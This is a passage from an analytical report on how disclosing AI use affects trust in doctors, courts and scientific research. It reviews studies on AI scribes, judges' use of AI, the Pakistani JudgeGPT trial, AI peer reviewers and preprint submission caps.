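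Routine satisfaction surveys ask patients about the doctor rather than the AI. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared visits with and without an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments. With the scribe, 82.0% of patients gave the doctor the top score for taking time to listen, compared with 76.6% without it. For likelihood to recommend, 77.6% gave the top score with the scribe and 75.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

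Emergency patients rarely know their doctor, so an existing relationship can't easily explain why these scores didn't fall. But doctors chose when to use the scribe, and may have favoured visits in which they had time to listen. The researchers adjusted for the severity of each case, which only partly corrects for that choice.

Other hospitals' scores have also stayed level or risen slightly. Davis, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care*, followed 49 clinicians in Rochester, New York, before and after they began using an AI scribe. Ratings of their concern for patients' worries rose from 94.3 to 96.2 out of 100, while two other ratings rose by amounts that could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group. The rise in concern was also larger among clinicians who used the scribe for less than half of their visits, so it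 is doubtful that the scribe caused it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that satisfaction did not change in another pilot. The largest analysis, AMIA's *Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI* (2026), covered about 50,000 surveys and found no significant link between scribes and patients' likelihood to recommend.

Scores this high have plenty of room to fall, so a large loss of trust should have been visible, but a small one could have been missed. A scribe may let the doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and that benefit could offset any dislike of AI in the satisfaction scores. A labelled AI message at Duke similarly combined a better text with a less welcome label. Some patients may also have paid no attention to the scribe. Note-taking is a modest use of AI, so these results are weak evidence of how patients would react to a doctor who let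 it choose their treatment.

Random assignment would remove the problem of doctors choosing when to use the tool. UCLA Health randomly gave some of its physicians an AI scribe for two months in late 2024. Its *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a plan to compare how patients rated the communication of the 238 physicians in the trial, with separate results for new and established patients. If an existing relationship protects doctors who use AI, the scribe should lower ratings from new patients more, or raise them less, than ratings from established patients.

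## Courts and the fairness of a judge who uses AI

A patient and a doctor usually want the same outcome, but a lawsuit has a loser. The losing side has a strong reason to doubt the ruling, yet the court still needs that person to pay the damages or move out of the house. A court's rulings therefore have to be correct and also accepted by people who think they are wrong.

### Why losers accept rulings

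Psychologists have studied procedural justice, the fairness of the way an authority reaches its decisions, since the 1970s. Their main finding is that people accept a decision more readily, even one that goes against them, if they think the process was fair. The classic works are John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975) and Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*. People tend to judge a process by whether they could give their side, whether the judge was neutral and gave reasons, and whether the court treated them with respect.

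AI could affect all of these. A tenant who explains in court why the rent was late wants the judge to listen. If the judge works from an AI summary of the hearing, the tenant may feel unheard even if the summary left nothing out. A judge can also decide first and then ask a chatbot to write the reasons, so written reasons, like the cover letters on Freelancer, are now weaker evidence of care. The effect on neutrality could go either way, since software doesn't dislike a defendant but can pick up biases from past rulings.

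### The experiment with three judges

Early research on AI in courts often concerned "robot judges", which *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) describes as systems that could replace human judges and decide cases automatically. *Algorithms in the court* (2023) summarises two of these studies. Yalcin and colleagues found that people tend to trust human judges more than algorithms, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people do not trust a fully automated process. But in the courts described below, a human judge still issues the ruling and AI helps with part of the work.

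*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) tested how people react to a human judge who uses AI. The researchers recruited 1,800 people in the United States through Prolific, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. In different versions, the judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone.

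Participants then described what they had read by choosing words from a list, which included positive words such as "honesty" and negative ones such as "biased". Each positive word added a point to the score and each negative word subtracted one. Participants also answered questions about legitimacy and fairness on 5-point scales.

| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
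| **Legitimacy** | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| **Fairness** | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| **Word score** | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Perceived legitimacy and fairness fell by about 0.2 standard deviations when the judge consulted AI and by about 0.4 when the judge relied on it entirely. These drops are similar in size to those for doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI. The word score fell much further when the judge relied on AI entirely, by about 1.2 standard deviations.

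The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The fairness score averaged the answers to four questions. One was about the judge in the story, and the other three were about judges in general, such as whether they seldom consider the views of all sides. If the story changed only the answer about this judge, that answer must have fallen by four times as much as the average, or about 0.9 points when AI made the decision alone. If the general answers fell too, then reading about one judge's AI use made people think less of judges as a group, a kind of spillover that the experiments on exposure did not measure. The published averages fit either possibility, but Fine and colleagues have made their data public, so another researcher could check.

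Participants chose more negative words for AI in sentencing than in bail decisions. When the judge relied on AI alone, the word score was 2.08 for bail and 0.81 for sentencing. One participant commented that AI could be useful for setting bail, while another objected that it could not take mitigating circumstances into account.

The judge in the experiment used AI to help decide the case, so the results may not apply to a judge who uses a chatbot to find precedents or edit a paragraph. The participants also had no stake in the case. Procedural justice matters most to people who have just lost, and they may be quicker to see AI as a reason to reject the ruling.

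### Differences by race

Fine and colleagues report in their abstract that Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than white and Hispanic participants did, and saw them as fairer. They suggest that people from communities that have experienced bias in the courts may see AI as a way to limit a judge's discretion.

The results support this only in part. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings (3.30, against 3.21 for white and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but those averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly between the groups. The pattern for fairness depended on the type of hearing. The table shows how much lower ratings were for the judge who relied on AI alone than for the judge who used expertise alone.

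| Participants | Drop in fairness, bail | Drop in fairness, sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| White | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Black participants objected to AI the least in sentencing but the most in bail. If they saw AI as protection against biased judges, it is hard to see why they would want it in sentencing but not in bail. Even in sentencing, they rated the judge who used no AI as the fairest of the three. Each drop in rated fairness compares two groups of roughly 100 people and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.15 points, so some of the pattern may be chance.

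Fine and colleagues also found that people trusted AI in the justice system more if they believed that judges trusted it. Each point of perceived trust among judges was associated with 0.38 points more trust among white participants and 0.65 points more among Black participants. The researchers conclude that judges' endorsement plays a critical role in public trust. But they did not randomly vary what participants believed about judges, and people who already like AI may assume that judges like it too.

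### What the public tells pollsters

The National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that works with state courts, polls the public about them. In 2024 it found overwhelming support for using AI to translate documents and simplify legal language, according to its *State of the State Courts*. However, Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds* reports that in the 2025 poll, 51% thought AI would do courts more harm than good, because of mistakes and reduced trust in decisions, while 31% thought it would help courts work faster by cutting paperwork and backlogs.

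These results don't show that opinion turned against AI in a year. The 2024 finding was about particular tasks that help people understand the court, while the 2025 question was about AI in general. The later question also set the risk of mistakes against the benefit of speed, though a person could reasonably expect both. Someone who chose the first answer may have been predicting that other people would lose trust, rather than reporting their own loss of trust.

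### How many judges use AI

Nobody knows exactly how many judges use AI, partly because most don't respond to surveys. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 US federal judges in the types of court they studied, and only 112 replied. Of those, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30%). Judges preferred AI tools made for lawyers, such as the one in the legal database Westlaw, to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

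Choosing judges at random doesn't help much if most of them don't reply. The 62% corresponds to 69 judges. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had used AI, the true figure for the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where in that range the true figure lies. Replies from appeals judges were especially scarce, with only six taking part.

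Jaitley and colleagues warn that judges' interest in AI, or their comfort in revealing that they use it, may have affected whether they replied to the survey. Some may have been less comfortable because the survey went out less than six weeks after letters were published in which two federal judges admitted that AI had played a part in error-filled orders.

About a third of judges permit or encourage their chambers staff to use AI, 20% forbid it, 18% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24% have no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had offered no AI training.

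State courts seem to have adopted AI more slowly, at least until recently. In a survey that Thomson Reuters published in July 2025, 17% of state, county and municipal court professionals said their court was using generative AI. Some of the others may have worked with judges who used it without telling them.

### Two withdrawn orders

Judges Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey issued orders that misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025 to ask whether AI was involved. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied in letters sent through the director of the federal courts' administrative office, and both admitted that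 their staff had used it.

An intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity, according to Particle News' summary of the letters, *Federal judges say staff used ChatGPT, Perplexity in withdrawn error-filled orders*. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges told Grassley the orders had not gone through their chambers' usual review. FedScoop adds that the judges also blamed staff for entering the orders on the public docket too early. By the judges' own account, human review failed as well as the AI.

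Both judges withdrew the orders and changed their procedures. Particle News reports that Neals banned clerks and interns from using generative AI for research or drafting. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, and staff must attach a printed copy of each cited case. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley about the wider judiciary's approach to AI, including interim guidance issued that July that allowed cautious use.

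In the Mississippi case, Wingate had blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges while the lawsuit against it continued. On 22 October 2026, a year after Wingate's letter, a federal appeals court cancelled that injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

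These accounts don't show how far public trust fell, or whether people objected more to the AI, the errors or the missing review. They suggest that courts are more likely than newspapers to be caught when AI invents something, because the losing side usually has a lawyer with a strong motive to look up every case in the ruling, while few newspaper readers check a quotation. But if a judge asks a chatbot who should win and then checks all the citations, the lawyer has no similar way to find out, and Wingate's printed cases would not reveal it either.

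### The trial in Pakistan

Two bad orders are poor evidence of how AI affects the work of courts in general. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger test in Pakistan, where the researchers worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asked a question, the system searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, gave the ten most relevant passages to the model and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open.

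The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 received only the general course.

The lectures greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who had them sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had the tool and the general course but not the lectures.

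Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first round of training in March 2024. The median share was about 20%. They estimate that a district with that share resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3%.

That estimate may be too high. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved about 32% more cases, or about 36 more a month based on the study's average of 115 per judge. Yet after 40 weeks, trained judges had sent only a little over 200 prompts each, or about 22 a month, so they would have had to resolve more than one additional case per prompt. The training may have improved how judges worked in other ways, or trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. The share of trained judges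 in a district also depended partly on how many had volunteered, which was not random, although districts with high and low shares had looked similar beforehand.

The researchers found no sign that faster work was worse. Parties appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, and in districts with more trained judges this rate fell by less than 1%. However, these were appeals within the trial courts. Decisions by higher courts would be better evidence of legal errors, but they may take several years.

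Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare rulings that the same judge had written before and after the training period. The model chose the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the lectures, and 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers' choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. But only 259 judges supplied suitable rulings, and the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers found little evidence of more biased language about women or religion.

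In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the model to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write a ruling without much guidance. Those judges come closer to the one the public rated lowest in Fine and colleagues' experiment, who relied on AI alone.

The trial surveyed only the judges, who became more supportive of AI, and did not measure public or litigant confidence. The appeal rate is the closest measure of whether losing parties accepted the rulings, since people who think the process was unfair have more reason to appeal. But litigants who didn't know about JudgeGPT could not have objected to it. The steady appeal rate suggests that the rulings were no less acceptable, but not that people would accept them as readily after learning that the judge had used JudgeGPT.

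### Delay as a cause of distrust

People can also lose faith in a court because it takes too long. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. A family whose land dispute has lasted years may care more about getting a ruling than about whether a judge or an AI drafted it.

If each of the 118 districts in the Pakistani study resolved another 1,848 cases a year, together they would resolve about 218,000 more, or 12% of the 1.86 million cases pending in the country's district courts. That would be a real improvement, but the backlog would shrink by that much only if people did not file more cases, and they may file more if courts are faster.

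American courts have less severe delays. In the National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, half of the court professionals surveyed in 2026 reported rising caseloads, more complex cases and persistent backlogs, although overall caseloads were still below pre-pandemic levels. In the survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and courts, court professionals predicted that AI would save them up to nine hours a week within five years.

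A court that uses AI to draft rulings faster can still give the parties a full hearing. If it uses AI summaries as a reason to cut hearings short, people get their rulings sooner but have less chance to speak, which procedural justice research suggests would make them less willing to accept the result.

Even when AI saves time, the court may get little credit for it. A litigant can read a notice that the judge used AI, but someone whose case took ten months can't know that it would otherwise have taken eleven. The experiments described here don't test whether people would accept AI in exchange for speed. A conjoint experiment could, by asking people to choose between a judge who works alone and rules in two years and one who uses AI and rules in one.

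## Science and belief in research done with AI

Research has two audiences, the public and other scientists. The public pays for much of it and acts on the results but can rarely check them, so it relies on other scientists to do so. They can check some of a paper but seldom have time to repeat the work.

### What the British public says

*Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* describes a preregistered, nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK. Of these, 77% supported public funding of scientific research in general, but only 42% supported it when generative AI was involved. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less if the researchers had used generative AI.

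The 35-point fall in support measures approval of funding rather than belief in the research, so it is not directly comparable with the much smaller drops in most experiments. Someone may think an AI-assisted study is reliable and still resent paying a professor for work that software did, much as people in the emoji experiment punished counters whose answers were all correct. When asked about "scientific research in general," people can also picture whatever science they like best, while the mention of AI gives them something specific to object to. Support might fall too if the question mentioned another unfamiliar tool.

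The survey question is also hypothetical because taxpayers may not be able to fund science without AI. If most researchers in a field use it, someone who wants a treatment for dementia has to choose between research done with AI and much less research. A person who answered no to the survey question could still prefer the research done with AI.

The answers about trust have the same weakness as the Trusting News survey of newspaper readers, because people had to predict their own reactions. Even taken at face value, the answers show that at least 60% of people did not expect to trust the science less.

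Support fell most among people who were scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger or female. It may have fallen further among scientifically literate people because it started higher. Science Museum Group's *Britain's science paradox* describes a different British survey, in which 84% of people with a lot of contact with science through work, study, family or leisure supported government funding for blue-skies research, compared with 44% of those with little. If mentioning AI reduced support to 42% in both groups, it would fall by 42 points in the first and 2 in the second, even though both would end up with the same opinion of AI.

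Better-informed people may also have more definite worries. In the museum's survey, 49% of people with the most contact with science thought the risks of new technology could not be properly controlled, compared with 35% of those with the least.

British scientists start with high public trust. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 4,262 UK adults in which 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven or more out of ten, and only 5% at three or less. The share giving a rating of seven or more fell to 34% for scientists who work in private companies, so a scientist's employer may affect public trust as much as the software the scientist uses.

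Some measures of trust in scientists were already falling for other reasons. According to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll*, the share of people who agree that scientists want to make life better for the average person fell from 82% in 2019 to 70% in 2025. The poll's report describes a loss of trust since the Covid pandemic. As with trust in news, a further fall in the next few years would not show that AI was the cause.

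### Summaries of clinical trials

Patients have a more direct interest in how scientists use AI, because AI may write the documents they read about a drug. The European Union requires companies that run clinical trials there to publish the results in plain language, and AI could do much of that writing. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe on how much they would trust trial documents produced in three ways.

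| How the document was written | "A lot" of trust | "A lot" or "some" trust |
|---|---|---|
| By AI, with no human review | 12% | 43% |
| By AI, with human review | 33% | 75% |
| By humans, with no AI | 39% | 86% |

Human review closes about three-quarters of the gap between the first row and the last, leaving 11 points. Schilke and Reimann also found that review does not remove the loss of trust, but the patients' answers suggest that it makes the loss much smaller, at least when people compare the options side by side.

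Doubts about AI's accuracy explain little of this. Two-thirds of the patients agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", but two-thirds also thought it very important for humans to help produce and review the documents. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one combined two claims, so those who agreed may not all have believed it.

Trust in an institution seems to carry over to its AI. Among patients with a lot of trust in drug companies and research institutions, 26% had a lot of trust in AI documents that no human had reviewed, compared with 3% of those with little or no trust in the institutions.

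Edwards and colleagues published these results in June 2026 but collected the data in March 2024, when the models were far weaker and 36% of the patients had never used AI. The survey was only in English, even in countries such as Italy and Spain, and fewer than a quarter of the people invited completed it. The non-profit organisation that ran it also provides trial documents to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

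*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) appears to support the opposite conclusion. The experiment compared GPT-4's short summaries of scientific papers with the summaries published alongside those papers in the journal. GPT-4's summaries were simpler. Readers who saw them without any label rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent, and understood the research better.

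The two findings are compatible because Markowitz's readers reacted to clear writing that had no AI label, while the patients reacted to the idea of AI without seeing any writing. The Duke study of doctors' messages measured both reactions and found that the better text outweighed the label. The same could be true of trial summaries, but neither Markowitz's study nor the patient study can show it. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with AI-written research blogs in eleven countries, comes closer, and its participants did not distrust the AI's text when they knew AI had written it.

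### Reviewers and the AI-use statement

Other scientists review most research before it reaches the public. Many journals and conferences now ask authors to say how they used AI, assuming that an honest answer will not count against a sound paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on AI systems acting as reviewers.

The study used 150 papers submitted to the 2027 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that requires every submission to include a section on AI use. The researchers changed only that section, creating versions of each paper with statements ranging from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews. The table shows how the average rating changed compared with a statement that no AI was used.

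| What the statement said AI did | Range of changes in rating | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Wrote code | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Helped with methods and analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| Planned and ran the experiments as an agent | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

The first three rows are good evidence that these reviewers do not much mind AI assistance, since the margins of error rule out a loss of more than 0.21 points. The evidence is mixed for AI agents. Three of the six reviewers marked the paper down even though the statement said that the authors had reviewed each step and took responsibility for the paper.

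The largest drop, 4.12 points, came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave a rating straight away. When it had to write a review first, the drop was 0.51. The statement also changed most of the other language models' ratings less after they wrote a review, though the differences were much smaller. News readers showed a similar pattern with headlines and full articles.

A small drop in rating can get a paper rejected, because conferences accept papers by rank. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer made every decision and accepted the top 27.4% of papers. They then added a statement to one accepted paper at a time, disclosing that an AI agent had run the experiments. For the three reviewers that gave lower ratings because of this statement, it raised the share of accepted papers that lost their place by 8 to 18 percentage points, after allowing for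 papers that a second review would have rejected anyway.

In one version of the simulation, the rise was 77 points. One of the reviewers, a system called Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating. In this version, the researchers ranked papers by the probability-weighted average rating instead of the most likely one, which separated papers that would otherwise tie. Many accepted papers then sat just above the cut-off, and a loss of 0.44 points pushed most of them below it. A real conference uses several reviewers and a human chair, which should reduce the effect.

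Leysen and colleagues call the drop a bias and argue that a reviewer who doubts an agent's experiments should examine the code and data instead of lowering the score. That is good advice for a reviewer who has time. But a paper does not show everything that happened in an experiment, and a statement about who ran it may be fair evidence about what the paper leaves out. Whether the lower ratings were a mistake depends on whether experiments run by agents are less reliable, which the study did not measure.

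The study is preliminary and used one wording for each level of AI use. The statement that AI did everything was also the only one disclosing AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility, so some of its penalty may be due to that omission. The researchers disclose that Claude helped design their experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

How human reviewers would react is less clear. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that changed only the AI-use statement and asked human reviewers to rate the paper. They describe three studies that come near it:

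- In one, decisions to accept scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had written them.
- In another, machine learning experts rated abstracts higher when they knew whether a person or AI had written or edited them than when they had to guess, and most often chose the version that AI had edited.
- In the third, which used real peer reviews, human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings if a detector found AI text in them, but did not do so with strong papers.

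None of these suggests that scientists reject AI-assisted work on principle. Grant reviewers also seem not to mind AI-written prose, at least when nobody points it out. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports that proposals with more AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists who use AI may differ from others in ways that also help them win grants, so AI may not be the cause.

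If reviewers penalise the use of AI agents but not AI assistants, authors have a reason to describe an agent as an assistant. The statements that Leysen and colleagues read are worded loosely enough to allow this. None of the 160 papers they sampled reported using no AI, whereas He and Bu found almost no disclosure in the journals they studied. A compulsory section can make authors mention AI, but they still choose how much to disclose. Only 24 of the 160 papers described AI doing research work largely on its own, and many used words such as "assisted", which could cover almost any share of the work.

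### Cheap papers

Scientists have another reason for doubt, which applies even to papers that disclose no use of AI. A competent-looking paper used to be evidence of effort and some grasp of the field. The Center for Open Science's *Evaluating AI impact on open research infrastructure* warns that it is now very easy to make something that looks like a paper but is not genuine research.

Some invented figures illustrate how much AI could weaken polish as evidence of careful work. Suppose careful and careless teams are equally common, and that 90% of careful teams but only 10% of careless ones can produce a polished paper. A reader can then be 90% sure that a polished paper came from a careful team. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 80%, the reader can be only 54% sure. If careless teams also write three times as many papers as careful ones, the reader can be only 28% sure. Readers then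 have less reason to believe a careful team's paper on sight, even though the team has done nothing wrong.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists "polished mediocrity" and eroded trust among the drawbacks of leaving AI agents to carry out research. The phrase "vibe researching" comes from "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what a program should do and AI writes it. Feng and Liu point out that a faulty research claim can mislead a whole field, whereas a faulty prototype wastes an afternoon.

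Theoretical computer scientists also face the problem of papers that may be correct and important but whose authors do not understand them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives this as a reason for new rules at the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences. The organisers write that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the area or why anyone cares about the problem. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk.

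The conference responds by asking for signs of understanding that are harder to produce than text. Every submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. Recording this can take an afternoon after a year spent on a proof, but someone who got the proof from a chatbot last week has to learn it first. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

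A video is still weaker evidence than a conversation. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, so a determined author could read out a script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step works. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos. The public will not see them, so the videos cannot help later readers decide what to believe.

The other rules rely more on reputation. Authors must give their names, partly because the organisers think they should be willing to stand behind their work, and the conference posts every submission publicly. A careless author therefore risks public embarrassment even if the committee rejects the paper. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. However, reviewers who know the authors' names may favour famous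 ones, which anonymous review is meant to prevent.

Newcomers have the most to lose when an author's track record replaces the paper as evidence. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a large computer vision conference, let researchers submit only one paper if neither they nor any of their co-authors has had work accepted at a listed venue. Other authors can submit up to 25. The limit is tied to who is qualified to review for the conference, but it also restricts talented outsiders.

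Submissions to STOC have about doubled despite the new rules. It lists 1,665 for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, though there might have been even more without the rules. ICLR's submissions tripled in a year, to 60,000.

Since 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Writing for arXiv, Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people well above it. AI has removed that limit, and arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier.

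The head of arXiv's editorial advisory council says that a fairly small share of authors submit many of the poor papers and use up the moderators' time (Gault, 2026). A cap on submissions should affect those authors most. But it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), a blog about astronomy and science publishing, predicts that large teams will take turns submitting.

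Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. After one month it is too early to say whether the cap has slowed the growth.

Rationing submissions gives authors a reason to send their best work, but it does not help readers judge a particular paper. It can also hold back good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on volunteers' spare time, just when AI lets a careful researcher go from question to result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an honest mistake uses up half of the month's allowance.

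Authors who leave much of the work to AI may also find it harder to persuade colleagues face to face. A post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, *What if scientists really were dispassionate observers communicating ideas without irrational commitment* (2026), describes speakers who seemed detached from their AI-assisted work. This is one listener's impression, but it resembles the loss of perceived commitment that Schilke and Reimann measured for the warehouse director.

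### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, work done with AI can be easier to believe than ordinary human work, because an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before.

If an AI system produces a proof of a famous conjecture in ordinary prose, experts may need months or years to check it. But anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a program to check whether every step of a Lean proof holds.

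To rely on a machine-checked proof, a mathematician needs to know that the checking program is sound and that the statement it checked is the conjecture. Many people have tested the program on other proofs, and the statement is usually short enough for an expert to read. The mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI or the person who used it. Elsewhere, people judge AI users less favourably on the grounds of their effort, their motives and how well they understand the work, but none of these affects whether a machine-checked proof is correct.

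Most people cannot read Lean, so they still depend on an intermediary, but any expert with a computer can repeat the intermediary's work. Mathematicians want to know that a theorem is true and also to have a feel for why. The check provides only the first, so it does not address STOC's worry.

Most research cannot gain credibility in this way, because its conclusions rest on observations. In a trial where a new drug appears to lower blood pressure, a computer can confirm that the average in the data fell by eight points and that the statistical formula was the right one, but both could be true even if someone invented the data. Nor can the computer confirm that the patients took the tablets, that a nurse wrote down the real readings, or that the people who dropped out were like those who stayed.

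Rerunning the analysis also doesn't show what else the researchers tried. Suppose the drug does nothing, and an AI agent tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 64%. If the paper reports only that one, anyone who reruns the code will get the same positive result. Agents make such searches easy, so it is more important for researchers to register their plans in advance.

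Judging empirical work took a lot of work long before AI agents could do it. Between 2019 and 2023, the Center for Open Science worked with 865 researchers to predict whether published studies were credible, according to APS Observer's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*.

Machine learning falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, since many of its experiments run entirely on computers and other people can repeat them with the code, the data and enough computing power. Leysen and colleagues would like AI reviewers to reproduce results and find mistakes in references, and people to judge how interesting or important a paper is. In a drug trial, an AI reviewer could catch an arithmetic error, but readers would still depend on the people who saw the patients and recorded what happened.

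## Which uses of AI and which disclosures cost the least trust

Few institutions can prove their work correct the way a mathematician can with the proof checker Lean. A newspaper or hospital that discloses its AI use has to limit the loss of trust through its choices about what AI does, how closely people check the result, how to word the disclosure, and whether to ask an outside body to vouch for the system.

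### The task

Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, ran a conjoint experiment with 683 people to test news disclosures that each named the task AI had done. Every disclosure made the news seem less trustworthy, though by different amounts. An editor can therefore reduce the loss of trust by choosing carefully which tasks to give AI, but probably can't avoid it.

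Reactions also varied with readers' politics and their knowledge of how journalists use AI. Mattis and colleagues describe five groups of readers with distinct preferences. Averages can hide such differences. If half of a newspaper's readers object to AI translation and the other half to AI illustrations, both uses will look only mildly unpopular on average.

Trust also depends on the purpose of a text and the share attributed to AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as an apology, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. Participants rated the author, were told that AI had generated or edited a randomly chosen percentage of the text, and rated the author again. AI had written all the texts.

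Trust in the author fell further as the percentage rose, and further for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions. But perceived competence fell less for personal messages. Readers of factual texts often wondered whether the author knew the subject or had checked the AI's claims, while readers of letters more often doubted the author's sincerity. One participant thought even 10% was too much for an apology, while another did not mind 10% in a guide to operating equipment.

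A hospital would therefore probably lose less trust by using AI for a leaflet on preparing for surgery than for a letter to a bereaved family. The experiment may exaggerate the losses, because asking people the same questions before and after a disclosure makes it obvious what the researchers want to know.

### Letting the doctor judge first

Some uses of AI in medicine may not reduce trust. Schaffernak and colleagues ran two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, who imagined being patients in four eye consultations. In some versions, AI highlighted features in images of the retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output straight away or only after making an independent assessment. The doctor always made the final decision, and participants rated their trust in that decision from 1 to 7.

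| How the doctor worked | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI highlighted features, seen straight away | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI highlighted features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | Not tested | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen straight away | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | Not tested | 5.35 |

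A diagnosis suggested by AI lowered trust by about 0.3 points when the doctor saw it straight away, but not when the doctor judged the case first. AI highlighting didn't lower trust in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

Many participants worried that a wrong suggestion from the AI would sway the doctor. In these stories, the doctor stated a view before consulting the AI, and one participant gave this as the reason for feeling comfortable. An independent assessment may not reassure patients if the doctor never tells them about it.

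This may help explain why what the AI was used for made so little difference in the advertisement for a family doctor. Patients who read only that a doctor "uses AI for diagnosis" have to imagine how, and some may picture the doctor reading an answer off a screen.

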